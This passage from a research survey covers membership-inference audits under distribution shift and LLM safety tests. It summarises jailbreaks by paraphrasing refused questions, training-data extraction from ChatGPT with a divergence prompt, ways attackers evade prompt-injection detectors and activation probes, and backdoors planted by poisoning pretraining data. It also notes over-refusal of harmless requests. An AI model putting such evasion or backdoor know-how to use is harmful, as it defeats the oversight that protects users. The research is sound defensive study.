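The blind baseline beat the attacks on both sets of images, and on one set of texts it scored 99.9% while a published attack scored 84%. That attack may have learned nothing about the model. On the other texts the attacks did better than the baseline, so they may have detected some real membership, but it is hard to say how much. One image benchmark, LAION-MI, was almost free of the problem. On it, the blind baseline identified 1.1% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, which is about chance, and the best attack identified 2.4%.

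### Reweighting the non-members

Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, treat inclusion in the training data as a medical treatment and the attack's score as its outcome. When members and non-members differ in other ways, comparing their scores directly is misleading, just as it is misleading to compare treated and untreated patients when doctors choose who gets a drug. To correct for this, they give more weight to the non-members that look most like members.

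A classifier estimates the probability p that a record is a member from its contents alone, and each non-member gets the weight p/(1 − p). Suppose, as before, that 70% of the old hospital's patients are over 60 and 30% of the new one's are. With equal numbers from each hospital, p is 0.7 for an older patient and 0.3 for a younger one, so the weights are 2.33 and 0.43. An attacker who labels everyone over 60 a member has a false positive rate of 0.3 before weighting. After weighting, the rate is 0.3 × 2.33 = 0.7, the same as the true positive rate, so the attacker's advantage falls from 0.40 to 0.

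Even and colleagues tested the correction in settings where they could measure the correct score directly. They trained an image classifier on a mixture of 90% clean and 10% noisy images and used non-members from a mixture with the proportions reversed. The score, which is the probability of ranking a member above a non-member, was 0.72 before the correction and 0.63 after it, close to the 0.65 they measured with non-members from the training mixture. They also fine-tuned a small language model on titles of White House statements from the Biden administration and used titles from the second Trump administration as non-members. The correction lowered the score from above 0.95 to close to the value of about 0.6 they measured with other Biden titles.

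For Pythia-12b, a large open language model, the correction removed most of the apparent leak for research papers and code. It had less effect for Wikipedia and web pages, where members and non-members were more alike.

In another test, on a simulated model with a differential privacy guarantee, the uncorrected attack did better than the guarantee allows, while the corrected attack stayed within the limit. Such a violation is a useful warning sign for auditors, because an attack that exceeds a correctly proved limit must be measuring something other than the effect of one record.

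The weighting works only if every kind of member also occurs among the non-members. If the new hospital treated only children, no weights could make its patients resemble the old hospital's.

### Estimating the missing non-members

*Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing without Retraining* (Yang, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate the scores the attack would have given non-members from the training distribution. It expresses the leak as μ, a measure related to ε. At a given μ, deciding whether a record was in the training data is at least as hard as deciding whether a number came from a normal distribution centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with standard deviation 1. A μ of 0 means no leak, and a μ of 1 allows a membership advantage of at most about 0.38. An audit reports a lower limit on μ, since a better attack might reveal a larger leak.

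The method works as follows:

1. The auditor uses a separate, ready-made network to turn each record into a list of 768 numbers that summarise its content.
2. On some of the shifted non-members, the auditor trains a small model to predict the attack score from these numbers.
3. The auditor applies this model to the contents of known members, which gives the score that a record of that kind would probably get if it had not been in the training data.
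4. Real scores vary around the prediction, so the auditor adds this variation back. If a non-member scored 0.2 below its prediction, the auditor takes a random member and subtracts 0.2 from the score predicted for it. A second version preserves the non-member's percentile instead of the difference.
5. The auditor runs the ordinary audit, comparing the members' actual scores with these estimated scores.
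6. Finally, the auditor estimates how much the result overstates the leak, and subtracts that amount.

The last step needs a case where the right answer is known. Yang and colleagues rank the shifted non-members by how much they resemble the members. They train the prediction model on the least similar group and use it to predict the scores of the most similar group, whose real scores they have. The difference in μ between an audit with the predicted scores and one with the real scores is the error for a shift of that size. They repeat this for 50 pairs of groups at different distances, fit a line near the top of the range of errors, and read off the error at the distance between the non-members and the members.

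For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the audit gave a lower limit of 0.76 when the non-members came from the training distribution. When the non-members were strongly brightened images, the limit was 1.51 before correction, which would mean an advantage of up to 0.55 instead of 0.30, and 0.42 after correction. When the non-members came from a collection that mixes CIFAR-10 images with shrunken ImageNet photographs, the correction reduced the limit from 2.00 to 0.59. For a language model fine-tuned on research papers from February 2023, the limit was 1.49 with the right non-members, and the two versions of the method gave 1.37 and 1.39 using papers from February 2026.

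The corrected limits were below those computed with the right non-members, as cautious lower limits should be, but using the brightened images reduced the measured leak by almost half. An earlier method that adjusts for the shift often gave limits near zero when the shift was large.

The method assumes that records with the same summary get the same range of scores in both populations. Yang and colleagues found violations of this assumption in two of their four data sets. They rely on the subtraction to cover the resulting error, and in their tests it did. They also report the larger of the limits from the two versions, which makes it somewhat more likely that the reported limit is too high. Their theorem guarantees only that, for shifts no larger than those in the calibration, the corrected limit probably doesn't exceed the one from an audit with the right non-members.

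### Audits that miss leaks

Shift in an auditor's own data can also hide a leak. In *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes*, Thaker, Kale and colleagues (2026) consider an auditor who wants to know whether a model's training data included images of child sexual abuse. The law forbids the auditor to collect such images, so the auditor has no examples of that category.

The strongest standard attacks rely on shadow models, which imitate the target model. A shadow model that has never seen a category gives it no probability, so the attack treats any confidence from the target model as evidence of membership and raises many false alarms. Thaker and colleagues tested this with 20 harmless image categories, leaving out one at a time. At a false positive rate of 1%, a leading shadow-model attack identified only 1.4% of members on average. An attack that learns which scores are unusually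 high for a given kind of non-member, and applies this to the missing category, identified 3.8%.

The choice of attack matters even without a shift. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, compared several attacks on the same CIFAR-10 model and found that they identified largely different members. Even three copies of one attack that differed only in their random starting points disagreed about many records. Combining attacks found five times as many members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The 50% accuracy in the experiment on Bayesian networks therefore shows that one attack failed on average, but another attack might still have exposed some of the training records.

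### Unusual records

The records most exposed to an attack are often unusual ones. Long and colleagues identified 16 such records, all handwritten digits, in models with little overfitting by comparing the target model with models trained without the record in question. This comparison doesn't require a second population, so the shift that distorted the earlier audits doesn't affect it.

*Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (Hayes, 2020) cites a study by Feldman and Zhang that estimated which training images a network was most likely to have memorised. These images were also strongly identifiable as members of the training set. Removing the most memorised 0.1%, which would be 50 of 50,000 images, did not change test accuracy, so test accuracy cannot be used to detect this leak.

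Protecting the privacy of unusual records may also make a model less robust to distribution shift. Hayes cites a finding by Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov that differentially private training reduces accuracy much more for groups with few examples than for others. The noise that hides a rare patient's record also makes it harder to learn from the few patients like them. If a hospital with mostly young patients trained a classifier this way, the classifier would probably lose more accuracy than an ordinary one when the hospital began to admit many older people.

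### Leaks from adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool, but it can also make the model leak more about its training data. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) compared six defences with ordinary training and found that all six made membership inference easier. These included defences that came with a proof that small changes to a training image could not alter the model's answer.

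A defence of this kind teaches the model to give the same answer everywhere within a small distance of each training image. Each training image therefore affects the model's behaviour over a whole region, and the protection carries over only partly to new images. An attacker can alter an image slightly and check whether the model's answer changes, since the answer is more likely to stay the same if the image was in the training set. Song and colleagues built attacks on this principle and found that the amount of leakage depended on how well the robustness carried over to new images, the size of the changes used in training, and the model's capacity.

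Hayes reproduced the main result with a standard network on CIFAR-10, using one-step and ten-step adversarial attacks in training. With equal numbers of training and test images, membership inference was always more accurate against the adversarially trained models. Both sets of images come from the same distribution, so the difference reflects membership, not a change in distribution.

He also asked whether the trade-off is unavoidable, using a simple model in which it is possible to calculate the generalisation gap. Each example has d features and a label of +1 or −1. Every feature has an average of μ times the label and a standard deviation of σ, where μ is now the strength of the feature and not a measure of privacy. Training on n examples gives a linear classifier with weights of limited size. For ordinary training,

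gap = K × e^(−nμ²/2σ²)

where K depends on d, n, σ and the size of the weights. For an adversary who can change each feature by up to r,

gap = K × [e^(−n(μ − r)²/2σ²) + e^(−n(μ + r)²/2σ²) − e^(−nμ²/2σ²)]

The adversary in effect weakens each feature from μ to μ − r, so the sign of the feature's weight depends more on chance differences among the training examples. With μ = σ = 1 and r = 0.5, adversarial training makes the gap about 40 times larger for 10 examples but about 1% smaller for one. When the adversary is weak compared with the features, adversarial training starts to widen the gap at roughly σ²/μ² examples, or about 100 if each feature were a tenth as strong.

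Hayes also proves that adversarial training always gives a smaller gap when r is exactly 2μ. But 2μ is the full distance between the averages of the two classes, so the adversary can make a typical example of one class look like a typical example of the other. Hayes concedes that the right label for such an input would change, so this case is not evidence that a useful defence can improve privacy.

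The result for small samples is more relevant, and Hayes found a similar pattern in real networks. He trained them on CIFAR-10 samples of different sizes, with adversarial changes limited to the usual 8/255 per colour value. With 200 to 500 training images, the adversarially trained networks were harder to attack than the ordinary ones. Both kinds leaked less as the number of images grew, but the ordinary networks improved faster and soon leaked less than the adversarially trained ones. A larger gap also didn't always make a model easier to attack, since with 500 images the model with the larger gap was sometimes harder to attack.

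Most developers have far more than 500 images, so adversarial training will usually increase the leak for them. One possible remedy is to stop training earlier. Hayes reports that Rice, Wong and Kolter found that this reduces the gap between a network's robustness on its training images and on new ones, which is the gap that Song and colleagues' attacks exploit.

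## Tests of language models on inputs unlike their safety training

Unlike the classifiers in the experiments so far, which learned one task from one dataset, a chatbot learns in at least two stages from very different data. When an input resembles the data from the first stage but not the second, the model may keep its abilities but stop behaving well.

### Two training distributions

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. This stage, pretraining, gives the model its knowledge, including some that its developers don't want it to share. They then train it further on a much smaller collection of example conversations and human judgements of its answers. This second stage makes it behave like an assistant, refuse harmful requests and withhold private information.

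*Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues, 2024) describes the safety data as a small region mostly inside the much larger region of pretraining text. Requests inside the large region but outside the small one can escape safety training, because the model knows enough to answer them and has seen few examples of refusing similar requests.

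*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure mismatched generalisation and distinguishes it from competing objectives, in which the model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse. So a harmful answer isn't always evidence of distribution shift. When shift is the cause, the result is the loss of rule-following that *You Are What You Eat* warned about.

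### Ordinary rephrasings of refused questions

Addepalli and colleagues started with 100 harmful questions from a public benchmark, on topics such as fraud and malware. They asked GPT-4o for about 1,000 paraphrases of each, using a plain instruction that didn't mention safeguards. They gave the paraphrases to several models, and another model graded each answer as safe or unsafe. The table shows how many of the 100 questions produced a harmful answer, and what share of all the paraphrases did.

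| Model | Original question, asked once | Original question, asked 100 times | At least 1 of 1,000 paraphrases | At least 10 of 1,000 paraphrases | Share of paraphrases that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 3 | 67 | 38 | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 3 | 68 | 33 | 2.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 2 | 53 | 24 | 1.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 29 | 40 | 92 | 84 | 26% |
| Mistral 7B | 35 | 70 | 91 | 90 | 36% |

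The first three models refused nearly every original question but failed to refuse some paraphrases. The original questions are public, and Addepalli and colleagues think this difference may have arisen because they were in those models' training data. If so, the models learned to refuse those particular questions better than the same requests in other words. GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B answered many of the original questions too, so their failures can't all come from a shift in wording.

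One success in 1,000 paraphrases is a lenient standard. If each paraphrase had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, about 63 of the 100 questions would meet it. At least 10 successes are harder to reach by luck, and GPT-4o still failed on 38 questions by that standard. A single rephrasing would have succeeded about 2% of the time, so these failures matter mainly for people who keep trying and for services with so many users that rare wordings turn up every day.

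The grader probably didn't often mistake refusals for harmful answers. When the team asked GPT-4o each original question 100 times, the grader flagged none of the 9,700 answers to 97 of the questions. It may have made more mistakes on harmless replies to paraphrases that had lost their harmful meaning.

How far a variant is in meaning from the original question also seems to matter. On GPT-3.5, fewer questions had a successful variant when the team counted only variants close to the original. Part of that drop occurs because a stricter limit leaves fewer variants to try. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages don't apply to current models.

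Safety training can also make models refuse harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues note that a model may refuse a question about Harry Potter's criminal history because it contains the word "criminal". A model may also refuse a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. Both errors would follow if the model had learned to react partly to vocabulary, which is a spurious feature of harmful requests, and only partly to a request's purpose.

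### Memorised text in ChatGPT

Pretraining also leaves a model able to reproduce some passages word for word. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) measured how much of this text an outsider could recover. They counted output as memorised if it contained at least 50 consecutive tokens found verbatim in the training data. To choose that length, they checked news articles written after the data was collected, found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens, and doubled that number.

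Researchers used short snippets of Wikipedia to prompt models with public training data, and generated a billion tokens from each model. Between 0.16% and 1.44% of each model's tokens belonged to memorised passages.

OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's training data secret, so the team built a substitute by combining four public collections of text, totalling 9 terabytes. If a long and varied passage appeared in both the model's output and these collections, the match was very unlikely to be a coincidence. The team tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a version of ChatGPT, which at first seemed to be the most private model in the study. Only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens it produced were memorised, compared with 0.85% for a sibling model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation.

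The team then found an unusual prompt that made ChatGPT eventually stop responding as a chatbot and produce text like that of a raw web page. Much of it was nonsense, but memorised text appeared about 150 times as often as in normal use, which would be about 3% of the output. For $200 they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of 15,000 outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as email addresses and phone numbers.

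These counts are lower limits. The researchers searched the web by hand for 494 of the outputs and found 150 of them, while the 9 terabytes contained only 70 of them. A full count would require OpenAI's own data.

### What changed afterwards

Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the prompt on 30 August 2023 and published 90 days later. According to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service*, ChatGPT then began to flag such requests as violations. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* notes that the written terms didn't mention repeated words and prohibited only automated extraction of data. Flagging a prompt blocks one way of extracting the memorised text but doesn't remove the text from the model.

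The prompt didn't work on any other commercial model that the team tried in 2023. Google later ran a similar test on its own models. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its technical report on that family, reports that the models diverged from their normal behaviour in about 59% of attempts, compared with about 69% for the earlier Gemini 2.0 Flash models. But only about 0.2% of the text that the models produced after diverging was memorised, and Google found no personal information in it. The 2023 figure of about 3% was counted differently, so it is only roughly comparable with the 0.2%.

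The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a 2025 version of *Scalable Extraction* that adds a second attack, in which an outsider fine-tunes the model on examples they choose. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning can make a model leak more personal information than it did after pretraining.

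Developers often remove duplicate documents before training to limit memorisation, because models are more likely to memorise repeated text. This helped very little in the open models Nasr and colleagues tested. For the smaller Pythia model, deduplication lowered the estimated number of distinct memorised passages from 4.4 million to 4.1 million, but the share of memorised tokens in the output rose from 0.45% to 0.58%. Developers can also delete names and other identifying details, but *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs* reports that attackers can often reconstruct them from context.

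### Whether the shift caused the memorisation

The model must have memorised the text before it received the unusual prompt, because a model's parameters don't change while it answers. It remains unclear whether the second stage of training had removed any of the memorised text or had only made it less likely to appear in ordinary conversation.

Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had produced, cut off the last 50 tokens of each, and checked whether the model would complete them from the rest. ChatGPT completed 3.5%. A related model without conversational training completed 75%, although its developers had probably fine-tuned it on different data. Both models apparently memorized the passages during a shared pretraining stage, and conversational training mostly hid them.

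The team chose passages that they already knew ChatGPT had memorised, so the 75% does not estimate how much the sibling model memorised overall. But it shows that a standard test can give the wrong result for a chat model. A tester who tried to make ChatGPT finish those passages would have wrongly concluded that more than 90% of them were not memorised.

The researchers suspect that the prompt worked by imitating the marker that separates documents in pretraining, so the model responded as if it were starting a new document. LLaMA 7B, an open model, reacted similarly internally to the same kind of prompt, but its output contained no training data. Gemini also diverged often from its dialogue behaviour but revealed little. Such divergence therefore causes a serious leak only if the model has also memorised sensitive text and its output happens to contain it.

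A model can leak memorised text without failing under distribution shift. The open models output memorised text when prompted with snippets of Wikipedia, which are ordinary inputs for a model trained on web text.

This evidence doesn't support the general claim that models more robust to distribution shift leak less training data. Larger models usually do better on unfamiliar data, but the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA produced memorised tokens at more than twice the rate of the 7-billion one (0.79% against 0.29%). Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B are similar in size and accuracy, but the number of distinct memorised passages found differed by a factor of 13. Some of that difference may come from how closely the public collections match each model's training data, though Nasr and colleagues doubt that this explains all of it.

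### Filters that block harmless prompts

Since safety training can fail, developers put separate filters around their models. Many filters are also learned models, and Amodei and colleagues warned that learned checks can share the weaknesses of what they check. One important kind of filter detects prompt injection, which is text meant to override a system's instructions, placed in a user's message or in a document that the system reads.

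In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three such detectors on 27,093 prompts. The best was a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a small language model. On new prompts like those it was trained on, it had an F1 score of 0.988. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The detector raised false alarms on 1.2% of harmless prompts.

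They then gave the detectors harmless prompts that discuss security, system instructions or similar subjects. They took some from public collections of conversations and wrote others to be as confusing as possible. They also retrained the detectors with 419 extra harmless examples like the ones they had written. The table shows averages over five training runs.

| Test | DeBERTa | DeBERTa, retrained | DistilBERT | DistilBERT, retrained |
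|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on familiar prompts | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| False alarms, security prompts from public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |
| False alarms, security prompts that the researchers wrote | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| F1 on medical, legal, financial and programming text | 0.960 | 0.947 | 0.889 | 0.862 |

Retraining almost eliminated the false alarms on prompts like the new examples but hardly changed their number on the others. DistilBERT's drop in false alarms on the public prompts could be chance. A developer who tested the retrained detector only on prompts from the same source as the new examples would have thought the problem was solved. Shire and Kim didn't try retraining on examples from the public collections, so a better choice of data might still help.

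Changing the alarm threshold didn't work either, because no threshold gave an F1 of at least 0.95 together with a false alarm rate of 10% or less on the public prompts. The lowest false alarm rate for DeBERTa was 22.6%. In one training run, about a third of the security-related prompts received a score above 0.9, so a reject option that sent only uncertain cases to a person would have missed them.

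The detectors also missed attacks when the subject changed. DistilBERT caught nearly all the attacks phrased in medical, legal or financial terms but only 43.5% of those phrased in programming terms. A much simpler detector based on word frequencies caught 91.6% of the programming ones. Both had false alarm rates of about 25% on legal text, although DistilBERT's rate varied widely between training runs.

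Shire and Kim point out that their security-related prompts concentrate difficult cases, so their result does not imply that a third of ordinary traffic would set off the alarm. But even without a shift, false alarms are a problem when attacks are rare. About 89% of DeBERTa's alarms would be correct if 1 prompt in 10 were an attack, but only about 7% would be if 1 in 1,000 were. The attackers in the benchmark did not adjust their prompts to the detector. Zhang and colleagues tested detectors against attackers who did, and the detection rate of one published method fell almost to zero on two older open models. Their own detector still caught 85% of such attacks on one of the models.

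### Probes and long inputs

A large language model used as a filter can double the cost of running a service. An activation probe is much cheaper. It is a small classifier that predicts whether a prompt is harmful from the main model's internal activations, the numbers that model already computes while processing the prompt.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts because training on very long ones cost 22 times as much. They then hid harmful requests in long prompts made mostly of harmless computer code. Some of these prompts were close to the limit of about a million tokens. The table shows the share of attacks each classifier missed and the share of long harmless prompts it flagged.

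| Classifier | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| New probe, trained on short prompts only | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the filter | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

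The linear probe fails because it averages a score over every token. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 2 and every other token scores −1. A prompt with 200 harmful tokens and 100 others averages 1, which would set off an alarm at a threshold of 0. With the same 200 tokens in a prompt of 900,000, the average is almost −1, well below the threshold, although the probe would still flag the request on its own.

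The attention probe weights some tokens more than others, but enough harmless tokens still dilute the signal. It raised no false alarms on long prompts because it almost never raised alarms there. An operator who monitored only complaints from legitimate users would have thought the probe worked well.

The new probe averages over windows of 10 tokens and uses the highest average, so harmless text elsewhere can't cancel the signal. But over a million tokens, the highest average has many chances to be high by accident. Some other probes that used a maximum caught every long attack but wrongly flagged 44% or 82% of the long harmless prompts. Finding a solution therefore depended on testing for both missed attacks and false alarms on long prompts.

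Google now uses probes of this kind in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which decided only when the probe was uncertain. The combination had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although these comparisons had large uncertainty. The error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic 10 times as heavily as a missed attack, so some of the missed attacks result from that weighting.

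Kramár and colleagues solved only the shift in input length. Their new probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. The researchers say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) uses a stricter design, testing each probe only on benchmarks absent from its training. Adding a request to classify the input consistently improved detection. But all the benchmarks consist of chat-style prompts, so it is still unclear whether the gain extends to long conversations or records of an agent's tool use, where such filters would be most useful.

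### Backdoors that ordinary tests miss

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the danger of poisoned pretraining text depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. Researchers used to describe this danger as a percentage, which made large models look safer because an attacker would have to poison an enormous amount of text to reach even 0.1% of their data.

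Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The documents were designed to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Adding 100 documents didn't create the backdoor, but 250 did at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

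Tests on ordinary inputs can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally unless the trigger appears. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor while fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, so that the model complied with harmful requests containing the trigger. Without the trigger it still refused, and it scored about the same on standard benchmarks as a model trained on clean data. A phrase similar to the trigger usually had no effect either, so a tester who tried one would probably still miss the backdoor.

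Trying every possible trigger isn't practical. If the trigger is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁵ candidates, and a tester who tried a million every second would need about 32 years. The trigger also has almost no effect on the average score over a normal test set. The model could therefore pass tests on text in every language and style and still fail on the one input the attacker chose.

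Differential privacy would help only at an unusually strict level. Developers would need an ε of 0.004 per document to stop 250 documents from multiplying the probability of any training result by more than e (about 2.7).

The finding has limits. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading models. Souly and colleagues got similar results with two other behaviours, switching from English to German and complying with harmful requests, but they planted those by resuming the training of an existing model or by fine-tuning. The number of documents needed to plant a behaviour may also grow with its complexity.

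Nobody knows how reliably such backdoors survive the later stages of training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) credits Souly and colleagues with showing that backdoors survive, but they say they didn't test this with realistic safety training. In their experiments, more training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors* also cites newer work in which poisoned text got through realistic pipelines for collecting web data, and other work in which the trigger never appeared in the training text, which makes the poisoned text harder to filter out.

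### What tests of closed models cannot establish

Outsiders usually can't tell which inputs are out-of-distribution for a closed commercial model, because developers don't publish the training data. GPT-4o refused all 100 original questions, which may be because it generalised well or because it had trained on them. Its responses to the paraphrases suggest that it had trained on the originals, but only OpenAI could check.

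Outsiders also can't tell which part of a service produced a refusal. After OpenAI began to flag the prompt from 2023, a tester who received a warning couldn't know whether the model had changed or a filter had blocked the request before it reached the model. If only a filter was added, another unusual prompt may get past it and expose the same memorised text.

A failed attempt to extract data doesn't show that there is nothing to extract. Nasr and colleagues argue that auditors need the base model, from before conversational training, as well as the chat model. They could learn from the sibling model only because OpenAI happened to sell access to it. Developers can run better tests by comparing a model's output with its training data, as Google did for Gemini, but outsiders then have to trust the result.

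Even a successful extraction gives only a lower bound on how much training data a model has memorized. A match in the 9 terabytes of public text shows that a passage was probably in the training data, but a passage without a match may have been there too. Membership inference might settle some of the remaining cases, but it has the same difficulty, because suitable non-members are hard to find when the training data are secret.

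Developers also update commercial models without releasing the old versions, so a test result applies only to the version available on the test date. A hospital that approved a chatbot after thorough tests in March may be using a different model by June, with different safety training and filters.
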